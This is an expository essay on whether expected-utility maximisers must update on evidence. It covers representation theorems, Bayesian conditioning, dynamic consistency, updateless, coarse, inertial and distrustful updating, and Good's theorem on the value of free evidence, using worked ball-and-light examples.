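# Must an expected-utility maximiser update on evidence? Agents that ignore what they learn about their options

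## Expected utility, evidence and the question in dispute

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, most often a person. The dominant version of decision theory is expected utility theory, which covers choices with uncertain results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". An act's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility (a number for how much the agent wants it). Economists often use the theory to describe how people do choose, but philosophers mostly use it as a standard for how people ought to choose. The dispute about evidence concerns this standard.

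The main argument for that standard comes from representation theorems, which prove that any agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* treats these theorems as the most compelling case for the theory, and names those of Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey as the most influential. The agent need not calculate expected utilities itself. If its preferences have the right pattern, some set of numbers reproduces them, and it is fair to ask how much else follows about the agent, including what it does after learning something.

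### Lotteries and the four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holidays. Any three numbers in the right order record this ranking, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 500. Averages of such numbers are meaningless. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 or 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 or 5 averages 2.5. If 5 is the top of the scale, replacing it with 10 leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first.

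Ramsey, in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, in 1944, got more informative numbers by using lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields each of several prizes with a stated probability. Suppose the traveller can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and we adjust the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, for example, Bangkok has to be at 4.

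This procedure takes for granted that the traveller values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from four axioms about preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
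- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.

If the set of outcomes is finite, an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function on those outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

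Continuity implies that people would accept a small enough chance of death for $10. They do so when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, although the axiom can look too strong because few people think they would risk their lives for $10. Independence matters most for what follows. Imagine two travel packages that depend on a coin toss. Both give Cardiff on heads, but on tails one gives Bangkok and the other Amsterdam. The traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, so under independence she prefers the package with Bangkok, whatever she thinks of Cardiff. The packages are worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8 and 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, and the Cardiff half adds the same amount to each. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* likens the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Independence makes preferences linear in probabilities, and most rival theories of choice under risk start by weakening it.

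The theorem assumes that the agent treats a compound lottery, whose prizes are further lotteries, as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall chances. A coin toss followed by the roll of a die counts as one event. The traveller compares her two packages before the coin lands, and the theorem does not cover her preferences afterwards.

### Savage's acts and states

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, but real choices seldom do. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far they apply to today. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage showed how to derive probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences.

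His theory starts from states and outcomes. A state of the world is a way things might be that the agent cannot control and is unsure about. An outcome is something the agent cares about. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state, and an event is any set of states. The table below adapts the Encyclopedia's example of a walker and her umbrella, using made-up utilities.

| Act | No rain | Rain |
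| --- | --- | --- |
| Stroll without umbrella | very comfortable (1) | miserable and wet (0) |
| Stroll with umbrella | comfortable (0.6) | comfortable (0.6) |

Preferences between acts can reveal beliefs about states. If someone would rather stake a prize on a coin landing heads than stake the same prize on tails, and she cares about the coin only for the sake of the prize, then she thinks heads more likely. Savage gave six axioms under which such preferences fix a single probability function over states. The axioms also yield a utility function over outcomes, and the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility given these two functions. The Sure Thing Principle, the axiom that corresponds to independence, requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers.

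The theorem requires Savage's agent to rank every possible act, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. This includes absurd acts, such as one that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The agent's ranking therefore covers far more than its choice set, the options open to it when it chooses. The walker can rank a stroll with an umbrella above a stroll without one even if she has no umbrella and so can't choose the first.

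Evidence about the choice set can therefore matter in two ways. If the walker finds the umbrella stand empty, she has one fewer option, but her ranking of the others may not change. But perhaps the stand is empty because someone else in the house heard the forecast and took the umbrella. The empty stand is then also evidence of rain, which is relevant to whether she should go out at all.

Savage's theory is also restricted, because the Sure Thing Principle is reasonable only if the agent's choice of act does not change the probabilities of the states. Carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, but smoking shortens lives, so the condition fails for a smoker who takes the length of her life as the state. Jeffrey's later theory removes this restriction by weighing each act's possible results by their probability given that act.

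### Conditioning on evidence

A probability function describes an agent's beliefs at one moment. The standard rule for revising them is conditioning, also known as Bayesian updating. For a hypothesis H and evidence E with a probability above zero,

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

When the agent becomes certain of E and learns nothing else, the rule sets its new probability for H to its old probability for H given E.

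Suppose the walker, before opening the curtains, gives probability 0.24 to dark clouds with rain, 0.16 to dark clouds without rain, 0.06 to a clear sky with rain later, and 0.54 to a clear sky and a dry day. An assignment of probabilities to combinations of world states and possible evidence is a joint prior. Her overall probability of rain is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. A stroll without the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 0.70 and a stroll with it 0.60, so she would leave the umbrella behind.

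Then she opens the curtains and sees dark clouds. Their prior probability was 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, so her new probability of rain is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60. The stroll without the umbrella is now worth 0.40, while the stroll with it is still worth 0.60, so she takes the umbrella. If her joint prior had treated the sky and the rain as independent, the same calculation would have given a 0.30 probability of rain, and she would have left the umbrella behind.

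### Preferences at one time and preferences over time

A second walker has the same utilities and joint prior as the first. She also opens the curtains and sees dark clouds, but she ranks her acts exactly as she did before and leaves the umbrella at home. Her preferences satisfied all of Savage's axioms before she looked, and they still do, because they haven't changed. Anyone who applied Savage's theorem to her at that point would find that she assigns rain a probability of 0.30 and that, given this probability and her utilities, she is choosing the act with the higher expected utility.

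This is because both theorems concern preferences held at one time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Savage's and Jeffrey's theories as apparently dealing with a single decision at a particular moment, and it treats sequences of decisions as a further subject. Applying Savage's theorem to the walker before and after she looks yields two probability functions. No axiom connects them, so the theorem does not require her to get the second by conditioning the first on what she saw.

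The gap is easy to miss, because conditional probabilities already turn up in the theory of a single moment. Before opening the curtains the walker can compare plans, where a plan is a rule fixing in advance what to do after each possible observation. Take one plan on which she carries the umbrella only under dark clouds, and another on which she never carries it. They agree if the sky is clear. They differ if it is dark, which has probability 0.40, and there the umbrella is better by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The first plan is therefore ahead by 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. The same goes for any two acts f and g that have the same outcomes wherever E is false:

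EU(f) − EU(g) = P(E) × [EU(f given E) − EU(g given E)].

If E has nonzero probability, an agent that satisfies Savage's axioms ranks plans that differ only under E in the same order as an agent that has conditioned on E. It plans as if it were going to update, but it might not carry out the plan. The second walker may have agreed, while the curtains were still closed, that dark clouds would call for the umbrella. Dynamic consistency means doing, when the time comes, what one's earlier best plan prescribed, and neither list of axioms includes it.

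Ulysses is an older example of preferences that do not fit together. Before he sails, he would most like to hear the Sirens, unrestrained, and then continue home to Ithaca. He also foresees that once he hears them he will want to stay on their island. Neither ranking need be incoherent on its own, but acting on the later one would keep him from sailing home, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. His desires change, whereas the walker's case depends on information. In both cases, though, checking the agent's preferences one moment at a time will not reveal the conflict.

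### Two opposed answers

One answer is that an expected-utility maximiser must update, because an agent that disregards evidence fails to maximise expected utility. Judged by the joint prior that both walkers share, never carrying the umbrella is worth 0.70, and carrying it only under dark clouds is worth 0.78. The second walker, who never carries it, therefore loses 0.08 in expected utility. Her preferences at nine in the morning may pass every test, but on this view an agent must maximise using its whole joint prior, across everything it might observe. The argument needs a further premise linking her later preferences to her earlier ones, which the axioms alone do not supply.

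Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in decision theory, gives the opposite answer in a December 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes or implies that an agent, on making an observation, stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently. If he is right, updating is a premise of the case for expected utility, so using that case to show that agents must update would be circular. An agent that rejects the premise escapes the usual arguments, including those based on a money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave the agent worse off even though it knew the series in advance and found each trade acceptable. Such an agent might be rational without having a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

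Garrabrant's agent differs from the second walker, who behaves as though she had never opened the curtains. His agent has looked out of the window and knows the sky is dark, but when it decides what to do, it still takes into account what would have happened if the sky had been clear.

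## Three ways to ignore evidence, and the prior that makes one of them Bayesian

Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red or blue, and a player guesses its colour. A correct guess pays 1 and a wrong guess pays nothing. Before guessing, the player sees a signal, a light that turns red or blue. Whichever colour the ball is, the light matches it 80% of the time. These facts give the following joint prior.

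| | Red light | Blue light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red ball | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Blue ball | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A player who conditions on a blue light divides 0.40 by 0.50, gives blue a probability of 0.80 and guesses blue. A player could "ignore the light" in three different ways.

The sceptic thinks the light has nothing to do with the ball. Her joint prior has 0.25 in every cell, which makes it an independence prior, one on which the evidence is uncorrelated with everything that matters to her choice. When she conditions on a blue light, her probability that the ball is blue is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50, the same as before. Red is still as good a guess as blue, so she can guess red every time without breaking any rule of Bayesian decision theory.

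The unresponsive player has the joint prior in the table. If asked in advance, she would agree that a blue light would make blue four times as likely as red. When the light turns blue, she still gives each colour a probability of 0.50 and guesses red. She is like the walker who saw dark clouds and left her umbrella at home.

The updateless player also has the joint prior in the table, and she accepts that the light turned blue. But she still counts the closed branch, the course of events in which it turned red, because she values a guess by the policy it belongs to. Matching the light is worth 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, and always guessing red is worth 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so she guesses blue, as a Bayesian would. The two players choose differently only in games where the payoff in one branch depends on what the player would have done in another.

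In this game, the updateless player uses the light as well as anyone could. The sceptic and the unresponsive player are easy to confuse with each other because both guess red whatever happens.

### A bet that separates the sceptic from the unresponsive player

An observer who records only the guesses can't tell the unresponsive player from the sceptic, because the sceptic's prior would always explain the unresponsive player's guesses. If the observer also knows that she gave the two colours even odds at the start, no other view of the light would explain them. A Bayesian's probability before a signal is the average of her possible probabilities after it, weighted by the chance of each signal. Guessing red every time is best only if red has a probability of at least 0.50 after either light. Since those two probabilities must average 0.50, both are exactly 0.50 and the light is irrelevant to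 the colour.

The sceptic and the unresponsive player differ in how they value a bet offered before the light comes on. Suppose a contract costs 0.60 and pays 1 if the light and the ball match. The sceptic values it at 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and refuses. The unresponsive player values it at 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 and buys. No joint prior with even odds on the colours accounts for both her purchase and her guesses, because the purchase requires the probability of a match to be at least 0.60 and the guesses require it to be 0.50. Once the light has turned blue, her contract is a bet on blue, which she now values at less than she paid. Betting arguments for conditioning rely on this gap.

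The test depends on the player giving red and blue even odds at the start. Suppose she trusts the light but thinks that 80% of the balls are red. She values the contract at 0.80. After a blue light, red and blue are equally likely, since 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for red and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 for blue. She too can therefore guess red every time, even though she is a Bayesian. A tester should first check that the player is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on blue.

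The contract is one instance of a general test. In an appendix to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) review what they describe as the standard justification for Bayesian updating in economics, and credit its earliest formal version to Paolo Ghirardato (2002). An observer records how an agent ranks acts before any signal arrives and how it ranks them after each signal. The acts ranked in advance can depend on the signal as well as on the state of the world. All these rankings have the expected-utility form. The agent is dynamically consistent if, whenever it prefers in advance to have f rather than g after a given signal, with everything else held fixed, it still prefers f to g when that signal arrives. The theorem is that an agent meets this condition exactly when its later beliefs come from conditioning a single joint prior over states and signals. The advance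 rankings determine that prior uniquely.

A small bonus for guessing red makes the unresponsive player abandon the plan she preferred in advance. Suppose she gets a bonus of 0.10 for guessing red, whether or not the guess is right. Before the light appears, planning to guess blue after a blue light contributes 0.40 to her expected utility, and planning to guess red contributes 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.15, so she prefers to guess blue. After the blue light, she values guessing blue at 0.50 and guessing red, with the bonus, at 0.60, so she switches to red. The sceptic prefers red with the bonus both before and after the light.

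If the observer knows only the agent's beliefs before and after the signal, Bayes' rule is much easier to satisfy. Noor and Yang cite a result by Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv (2016) which implies that, with two colours, beliefs fit Bayes' rule whenever the starting probability lies strictly between the later ones. For example, a player who begins at 0.50 for red and moves to 0.55 after a red light and 0.45 after a blue one is following Bayes' rule for a light that is right 55% of the time, even though her beliefs move only slightly. But no prior fits a player who moves from 0.50 to 0.60 for red after either light.

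Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, prove an "anything goes" result for messages with richer content, such as "red is at least twice as likely as blue". If the analyst may choose the agent's joint prior over states and messages, essentially any way of updating counts as Bayesian. They take this as a reason to distrust explanations that rely on an unrestricted joint prior. It also means that calling someone who ignores evidence "Bayesian with some prior" explains very little until something like the advance bet has identified the prior.

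### Coarse updating: evidence too weak to matter

The unresponsive player has counterparts in economic models of agents that maximise expected utility at every moment but do not follow Bayes' rule when they update between moments. Jakobsen (2025), in *Coarse Bayesian Updating*, describes an agent that can hold only a limited set of beliefs. The agent divides all possible probability distributions into cells and picks one distribution in each cell to represent it. The cells are convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in a cell is also in that cell. When a signal arrives, the agent finds the cell containing the distribution that Bayes' rule gives and adopts that cell's representative as its new belief.

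In the ball game a belief is a probability of red, so the cells are intervals. Suppose all values strictly between 0.15 and 0.85 form one cell, represented by 0.50, and each value outside that range is its own cell. Starting from 0.50, the coarse agent then ignores weak evidence but updates fully on strong evidence. A light that is right 80% of the time would take a Bayesian to 0.80 or 0.20, but both values are in the middle cell, so the coarse agent stays at 0.50. A light that is right 90% of the time takes both agents to 0.90 or 0.10.

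Jakobsen proves that an agent updates in this way exactly when three axioms hold:

- Homogeneity: only the ratios between a signal's probabilities in different states matter. A signal with probability 0.8 if the ball is red and 0.2 if it is blue has the same effect as a much rarer one with probabilities 0.008 and 0.002.
- Cognizance: if two signals would each lead the agent to the same belief, then learning only that one or other of them occurred leads to that belief too.
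- Confirmation: if the Bayesian answer is itself one of the beliefs in the agent's stock, the agent adopts it.

Bayes' rule satisfies all three. Under mild technical conditions, adding the converse of any one of them makes the agent fully Bayesian. The converse of homogeneity is that two signals with the same effect must have the same probability ratios. The coarse agent violates this converse, since a red light and a blue light point in opposite directions but both leave his belief at 0.50. Jakobsen therefore calls this a "small" departure from Bayes' rule.

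It need not be small over time. Suppose several lights respond to the same ball, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others given the ball's colour. Two blue lights multiply the odds on blue by 4 × 4 = 16, which gives blue a probability of 16/17, about 0.94. A coarse agent who considers both lights together crosses the boundary and adopts that probability. One who considers them one at a time, and remembers only his current belief, returns to 0.50 after each, however many blue lights he sees in a row.

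The result is worse in one of Jakobsen's examples, restated here in terms of the ball. The ball is red, but the agent ignores every red light and takes every blue one at face value. Of a hundred lights, about eighty are red and about twenty are blue, and each blue one multiplies his odds on blue by four. He becomes all but certain that the ball is blue, whereas a Bayesian who saw the same lights would have concluded that it is red.

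This agent is unresponsive rather than a sceptic. To calculate how much the agent values information before receiving it, Jakobsen assumes that the agent uses the correct probabilities for the signals and correctly forecasts his own later beliefs. Such an agent would buy the contract on a match at 0.60 but still guess as if the light were uninformative.

To know that a signal is too weak to bother with, the agent may have to compute the Bayesian answer and see which cell it is in, but then he has already done the work he is supposed to be avoiding. Jakobsen deals with this by proving that a second description fits the same behaviour. In this description, the agent first distorts the signal and then applies Bayes' rule to the distorted version, so he treats a weak signal as uninformative. I think this is a more natural account of inattention. The two descriptions are equivalent for a single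 signal, but they can lead to different beliefs when an agent processes a sequence of signals one at a time.

### Inertial updating: the smallest change of belief

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, start instead from the idea that people change their beliefs as little as the evidence allows. When the agent learns an event E, it must adopt a distribution that assigns no probability to states outside E, and it picks the one closest to its prior. The measure of distance is subjective, and the only condition on it is that no other distribution is as close to the prior as the prior itself.

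In the ball example, each cell of the table is a state. Learning that the light is blue rules out the left column, which held half the probability, and leaves the right column, with 0.10 on red and 0.40 on blue. The agent has to move the other 0.50 into this column, and the measure of distance determines how much goes to each cell.

| How the agent updates | Probability of blue after a blue light |
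| --- | --- |
| Keep the ratio 1:4 (Bayes' rule) | 0.80 |
| Minimise ordinary straight-line distance, which adds 0.25 to each cell | 0.65 |
| Grether's rule, signal exponent 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Grether's rule, signal exponent 0 | 0.50 |

In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a rule that multiplies a power of the prior by a power of the signal's probability. With both exponents at 1, it is Bayes' rule. An exponent of 1/2 on the signal's probability turns odds of 4 to 1 into 2 to 1, and an exponent of 0 removes the signal's effect. Dominiak and colleagues show that suitable distances generate all these rules. So an agent that is certain the light turned blue but doesn't change its view of the ball is a limiting case of inertial updating.

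The model rests on three axioms, which are worth comparing with the case for conditioning. First, the agent must satisfy the usual expected-utility axioms after every event, and its attitude to lotteries with known probabilities must not change. Second, after learning E, the agent must be indifferent between any two acts that have the same outcomes throughout E. The paper calls this forward-looking property consequentialism. Third, the agent must satisfy dynamic coherence. If learning A would make it certain of B, learning B would make it certain of C, and learning C would make it certain of A, then it must have the same preferences after learning each of the three.

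These axioms hold exactly when some distance function describes the agent's updating. They don't require Bayes' rule. An agent can maximise expected utility at each moment, disregard the closed branches and keep its certainties coherent, and still learn nothing about the ball from the light. If we add dynamic consistency, Bayes' rule follows for every event with a positive prior probability. Showing that the agent is making an error therefore requires an argument for dynamic consistency in particular.

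Even dynamic consistency does not constrain how an agent updates on an event with prior probability zero. An agent might give heads and tails probability 1/2 each and then learn that the coin landed on neither face. Conditioning would require dividing by zero, but an inertial agent can still move to the closest distribution consistent with what it learned, perhaps one on which the coin is standing on its edge. Dominiak and colleagues also prove that their model is equivalent in behaviour to Pietro Ortoleva's 2012 hypothesis-testing model. Ortoleva's agent applies Bayes' rule to evidence it considered likely enough, but can replace its prior when something too improbable happens. Agents can therefore depart from Bayes' rule by overreacting to surprises as well as by neglecting evidence.

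A weighted version of the model drops forward-looking choice and makes the new belief a mixture of the prior and the inertial answer. If each gets half the weight and the inertial part uses Bayes' rule, then after a blue light the agent assigns probability 0.20 to a red ball with a red light, 0.05 to a blue ball with a red light, 0.15 to a red ball with a blue light and 0.60 to a blue ball with a blue light. It therefore assigns 0.65 to the ball being blue, and 0.25 to the light having been red, even though it has just learned that the light was blue.

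The weighted agent and the updateless player both take the red light into account despite information that the light was blue, but for different reasons. Dominiak and colleagues suggest that the weighted agent may find the information unreliable or may not remember it properly. It gives the red light some probability because, for all it knows, the light really was red. The updateless player is certain that the light was blue but still cares how her policy would have done if it had been red.

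Dominiak and colleagues (2025) extend the model to agents who cannot condition on a report because they have no joint prior over reports and states. Their main example is a patient's treatment, which may bring no improvement, partial improvement or complete improvement. An AI-assisted assessment reports that 80% of similar patients improved at least partly. Dominiak and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume the decision maker already had a probability for every report such a system might produce in each state. But she can adopt the belief closest to her prior that gives improvement a probability of 0.80. If her prior was 0.50 for none, 0.30 for partial and 0.20 for complete, and she keeps the ratio between the last two, she moves to 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32.

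An agent of this kind sometimes ignores information because its belief already agrees with it. If a player who gives red a probability of 0.50 is told that the probability is between 0.40 and 0.60, the closest permitted belief is the one she already has. The paper reports an experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) on how people respond to qualitative recommendations from an AI system. Subjects did not update when a recommendation agreed with their prior, but moved significantly towards it when it contradicted their prior, which is some evidence that people behave this way. Whether they knew how the recommendations arose made almost no difference.

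### Distrust of the source

Sometimes a person who seems to neglect evidence simply doesn't believe what she was told about it. In the ball game, players were assumed to accept the 80% figure. A player who suspects that the light is faulty conditions on it using a different joint prior, so she seems to underreact to an observer who insists on 80%.

Noor and Yang work out when this defence is available. In their model someone tells the agent how signals arise, giving the probability of each signal in each state, and the agent then sees a signal. They first list axioms that together amount to conditioning on the stated probabilities. One of these is homogeneity, the same property that Jakobsen uses. They then drop homogeneity, keep the rest, and prove that the agent's new probability for a state is proportional to

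prior × [τ × stated probability of the signal + (1 − τ) × its probability on the agent's alternative theory].

The number τ (0 < τ ≤ 1) measures how much the agent trusts what she has been told. The alternative theory is her account of where the signals come from if the official account is false. Suppose τ is 0.5 and she thinks a faulty light would turn red or blue at random. Then she treats the light as right with probability 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65. She values the contract on a match at 0.65, moves to a probability of 0.65 when the light comes on, and bets consistently throughout.

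Homogeneity fails for her because rare signals make her suspicious. In Noor and Yang's example, she receives a text message asking for money. A family member would send one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not, and an acquaintance with probability 0.0002 if in need and 0.0001 if not. The ratio is 2 to 1 in both cases, so if she fully trusted the message and began with a probability of 0.50 that the sender was in need, either message would raise it to 0.67. Now suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the message comes from a scammer, who always asks. The family member's message then raises her probability to about 0.66, but the acquaintance's raises it to only about 0.502, because a request from an acquaintance is so unlikely that a scam is the better explanation.

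Distrust can also produce what looks like confirmation bias. Take a player who begins with 0.90 on red and has the same half-trust in the 80% light. A red light raises her trust from 0.50 to about 0.60, and a blue light lowers it to about 0.34, because blue would be more surprising from a sound light than from a random one. After a blue light she still gives red 0.83, where a trusting player would have dropped to 0.69. If the light is sound and her prior is accurate, her probability for red after the signal will average about 0.914, slightly above her initial 0.90. On average the evidence strengthens her existing belief, although she has conditioned correctly on her joint prior.

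This defence requires the agent to give the official account some positive probability and to have a definite alternative theory, or a weighted average of several. Both her trust and her alternative theory must also stay the same as the stated probabilities vary. This last condition is demanding. A swindler who wants people to believe in red will always show a red light if he has announced that red light stands for red, but always a blue one if he has announced that blue light does, so no single alternative theory covers both announcements. Trust can vary too, since a claim of near-perfect accuracy may make people suspicious. Noor and Yang acknowledge both problems and restrict the theorem to sets of announcements across which trust and the alternative theory stay constant.

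The model does not account for someone who ignores every signal from every source. If the alternative is a random light, any trust above zero leaves the player believing that the light is right more often than not, so at even odds she follows it. She can treat an 80% light as worthless only if the alternative is a light that misleads. If τ is 0.625 and a faulty light always shows the wrong colour, she believes the light is right with probability 0.625 × 0.80 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.50. But the same player would take a 90% light to be right with probability 0.56 and follow it, and would take a 70% light to be right with probability 0.44 and guess the opposite. Noor and Yang's richness axiom also excludes an agent that never updates on any signal. The sceptic, whose prior puts 0.25 in every cell, is still a Bayesian, but limited trust in this sense does not explain why she ignores the evidence.

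The theorem gives a way to tell distrust from several other failings. Coarse updating and Grether's rule both satisfy homogeneity, so an agent who follows either responds the same way when a signal becomes rarer but its probability ratios don't change. A distrustful agent may respond differently. The test is not conclusive, because Ortoleva's agent also treats rare evidence differently, by abandoning its prior. Incomplete trust seems to be common. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they were not completely confident in the stated source of their information.

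### A Bayesian who is certain of his own brilliance

If someone's beliefs fit a joint prior, they are consistent, but the prior itself may not have been sensible. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, illustrate this with a graduate student who assigns probability 1 to being among the best economists in the world and makes his decisions accordingly. When he fails his preliminary exams, he conditions on the failure, as he should, and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise the depth of his ideas.

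His reasoning is consistent with Bayes' rule. If the probability that he is not brilliant is zero, then the probability that he is not brilliant and fails is also zero, and dividing it by the probability of failing still gives zero. Failing can therefore change only his other beliefs. Suppose he initially thinks his professors are 95% likely to be competent, and that competent examiners would fail a genius 1% of the time and incompetent ones 50% of the time. The probability that they are competent and fail him once is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and the probability that they are incompetent and fail him once is 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. After one failure, his probability that they are incompetent rises from 0.05 to about 0.72. If the same examiners fail him again, and he treats the two results as independent given their competence, it rises to about 0.99.

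He changes his mind a great deal and passes every test of consistency so far. But as Gilboa and colleagues point out, he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms and Bayes' rule, and we might still agree that he is delusional.

The sceptic can be just as unreasonable. Suppose she has watched the light match the ball in 800 of 1,000 earlier rounds. A player who began by treating every level of reliability as equally likely would now expect a match with probability 801/1,002, or about 0.80. But the sceptic may have a prior on which each light is independent of its ball, whatever happened in earlier rounds. She then conditions on the whole record and still values the contract on a match at 0.50, without violating Savage's axioms or Bayes' rule.

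Gilboa and colleagues regard Bayes' rule as almost unassailable as a standard, provided that the agent applies it to a full description of everything that might matter, including how information reaches her. They object instead that economists treat internal consistency as the whole of rational belief and have no account of where a reasonable prior comes from. If the description is complete, the prior must already cover any information that could help someone choose it, so it has to be the belief she had before she got that information. They also argue that people often know too little to settle on a single prior, and that a rational person need not have one.

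When the prior excludes the truth, Bayes' rule may not be the best way to learn. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayesian updating in learning problems where the agent's model is wrong. If the student is not a brilliant economist, his model is wrong, and conditioning on more exam results will not lead him to the truth.

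## What free evidence is worth, and when ignoring it costs nothing

In the ball game, a player who guesses without looking at the light wins half the time, and one who matches the light wins 80% of the time. The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. If an agent maximises expected utility and will condition on what it sees, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers its expected utility. Looking raises it if the evidence could change the choice.

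Others saw this before Good. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits both Savage and Good with proofs, and extends Good's argument to evidence the agent is not certain of. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

### Good's proof

Write P(s and e) for the joint prior probability of state s together with evidence e, and u(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s. An agent that chooses without looking must take one act for all cases. The best it can do is

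value without looking = max over a of [ Σ over e and s of P(s and e) × u(a, s) ].

An agent that looks first can choose a different act after each e. It conditions, and takes the act with the highest expected utility given e. To see what this contributes in advance, multiply by the chance of e. Since P(e) × P(s given e) = P(s and e), the total over all the possible evidence is

value of looking first = Σ over e of [ max over a of Σ over s of P(s and e) × u(a, s) ].

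The two formulas differ only in whether the agent maximises before or after summing over the possible evidence. Let a* be the best act without looking. After any evidence e, the agent can still choose a*, so the act it chooses contributes at least as much to the sum as a* would. Summing over every e gives the theorem. The gain is zero if a single act is best whatever the evidence, and positive otherwise.

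In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that can pick the best tax regime for each American state separately will do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that must pick a single regime for all fifty.

The table below applies the proof to the ball game. Each entry is what a guess contributes to the chance of winning.

| | Red light | Blue light | Total |
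| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess red | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Guess blue | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Better guess for each light | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The light is therefore worth 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on average, and a player who will condition on it should pay up to that much to see it. Because the light is wrong one time in five, a player who follows it will sometimes lose a round that she would have won without it.

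For the sceptic, whose independence prior has 0.25 in every cell, both ways of playing are worth 0.50, so the light is worth nothing. It can also be worth nothing to someone who trusts it, such as the player who thinks 80% of the balls are red. She expects to win 80% of the time whether she always guesses red or matches the light, so in this game she loses nothing by ignoring it. If she could also bet on blue at 3 to 1, she would lose something by ignoring the light, because that bet is worth taking only after a blue light.

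### What the proof takes for granted

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". The algebra is sound, so any counterexample must violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

Looking must be free, meaning that it takes no money or time and closes off no other opportunities. A player who had to pay 0.35 to see the light would do better to guess.

The choice set must stay the same, because the proof requires a* to still be available after looking. Suppose the player can also take a guaranteed 0.90, but the offer lapses if she looks at the light. She should take the 0.90, because the best she can do after looking is 0.80.

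Gathering the evidence must not affect the events that success depends on. For example, a cook who opens the oven to see whether a soufflé has risen may make it collapse.

The agent must also expect to condition on what it learns and then choose the act that is best by its new beliefs. Ahmed and Salow point out that Good makes this assumption and that his argument needs it. A player who knew that she always confused the two colours would expect to win only 20% of the time after looking, so she should not look.

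The formula also assumes, less obviously, that the possible pieces of evidence do not overlap, since it adds up over them as if exactly one were true. Ahmed and Salow question this assumption with an example adapted from Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells the agent the hand's position to within one place. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it is at 52, she learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53, which overlaps with what she would learn if it were at 53.

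Now suppose she can buy either of two bets for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, the other if it is even. Without looking, she gives each a probability of 1/2 and buys neither. If she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so she gives "even" a probability of 2/3, buys that bet, and loses 60 cents because 53 is odd. If the hand is at an even number, she buys the bet on odd and loses again. She can work this out beforehand, so she should not look, even though looking is free and she will condition on exactly what she learns. Looking would do no harm if she could rely on herself to buy nothing afterwards.

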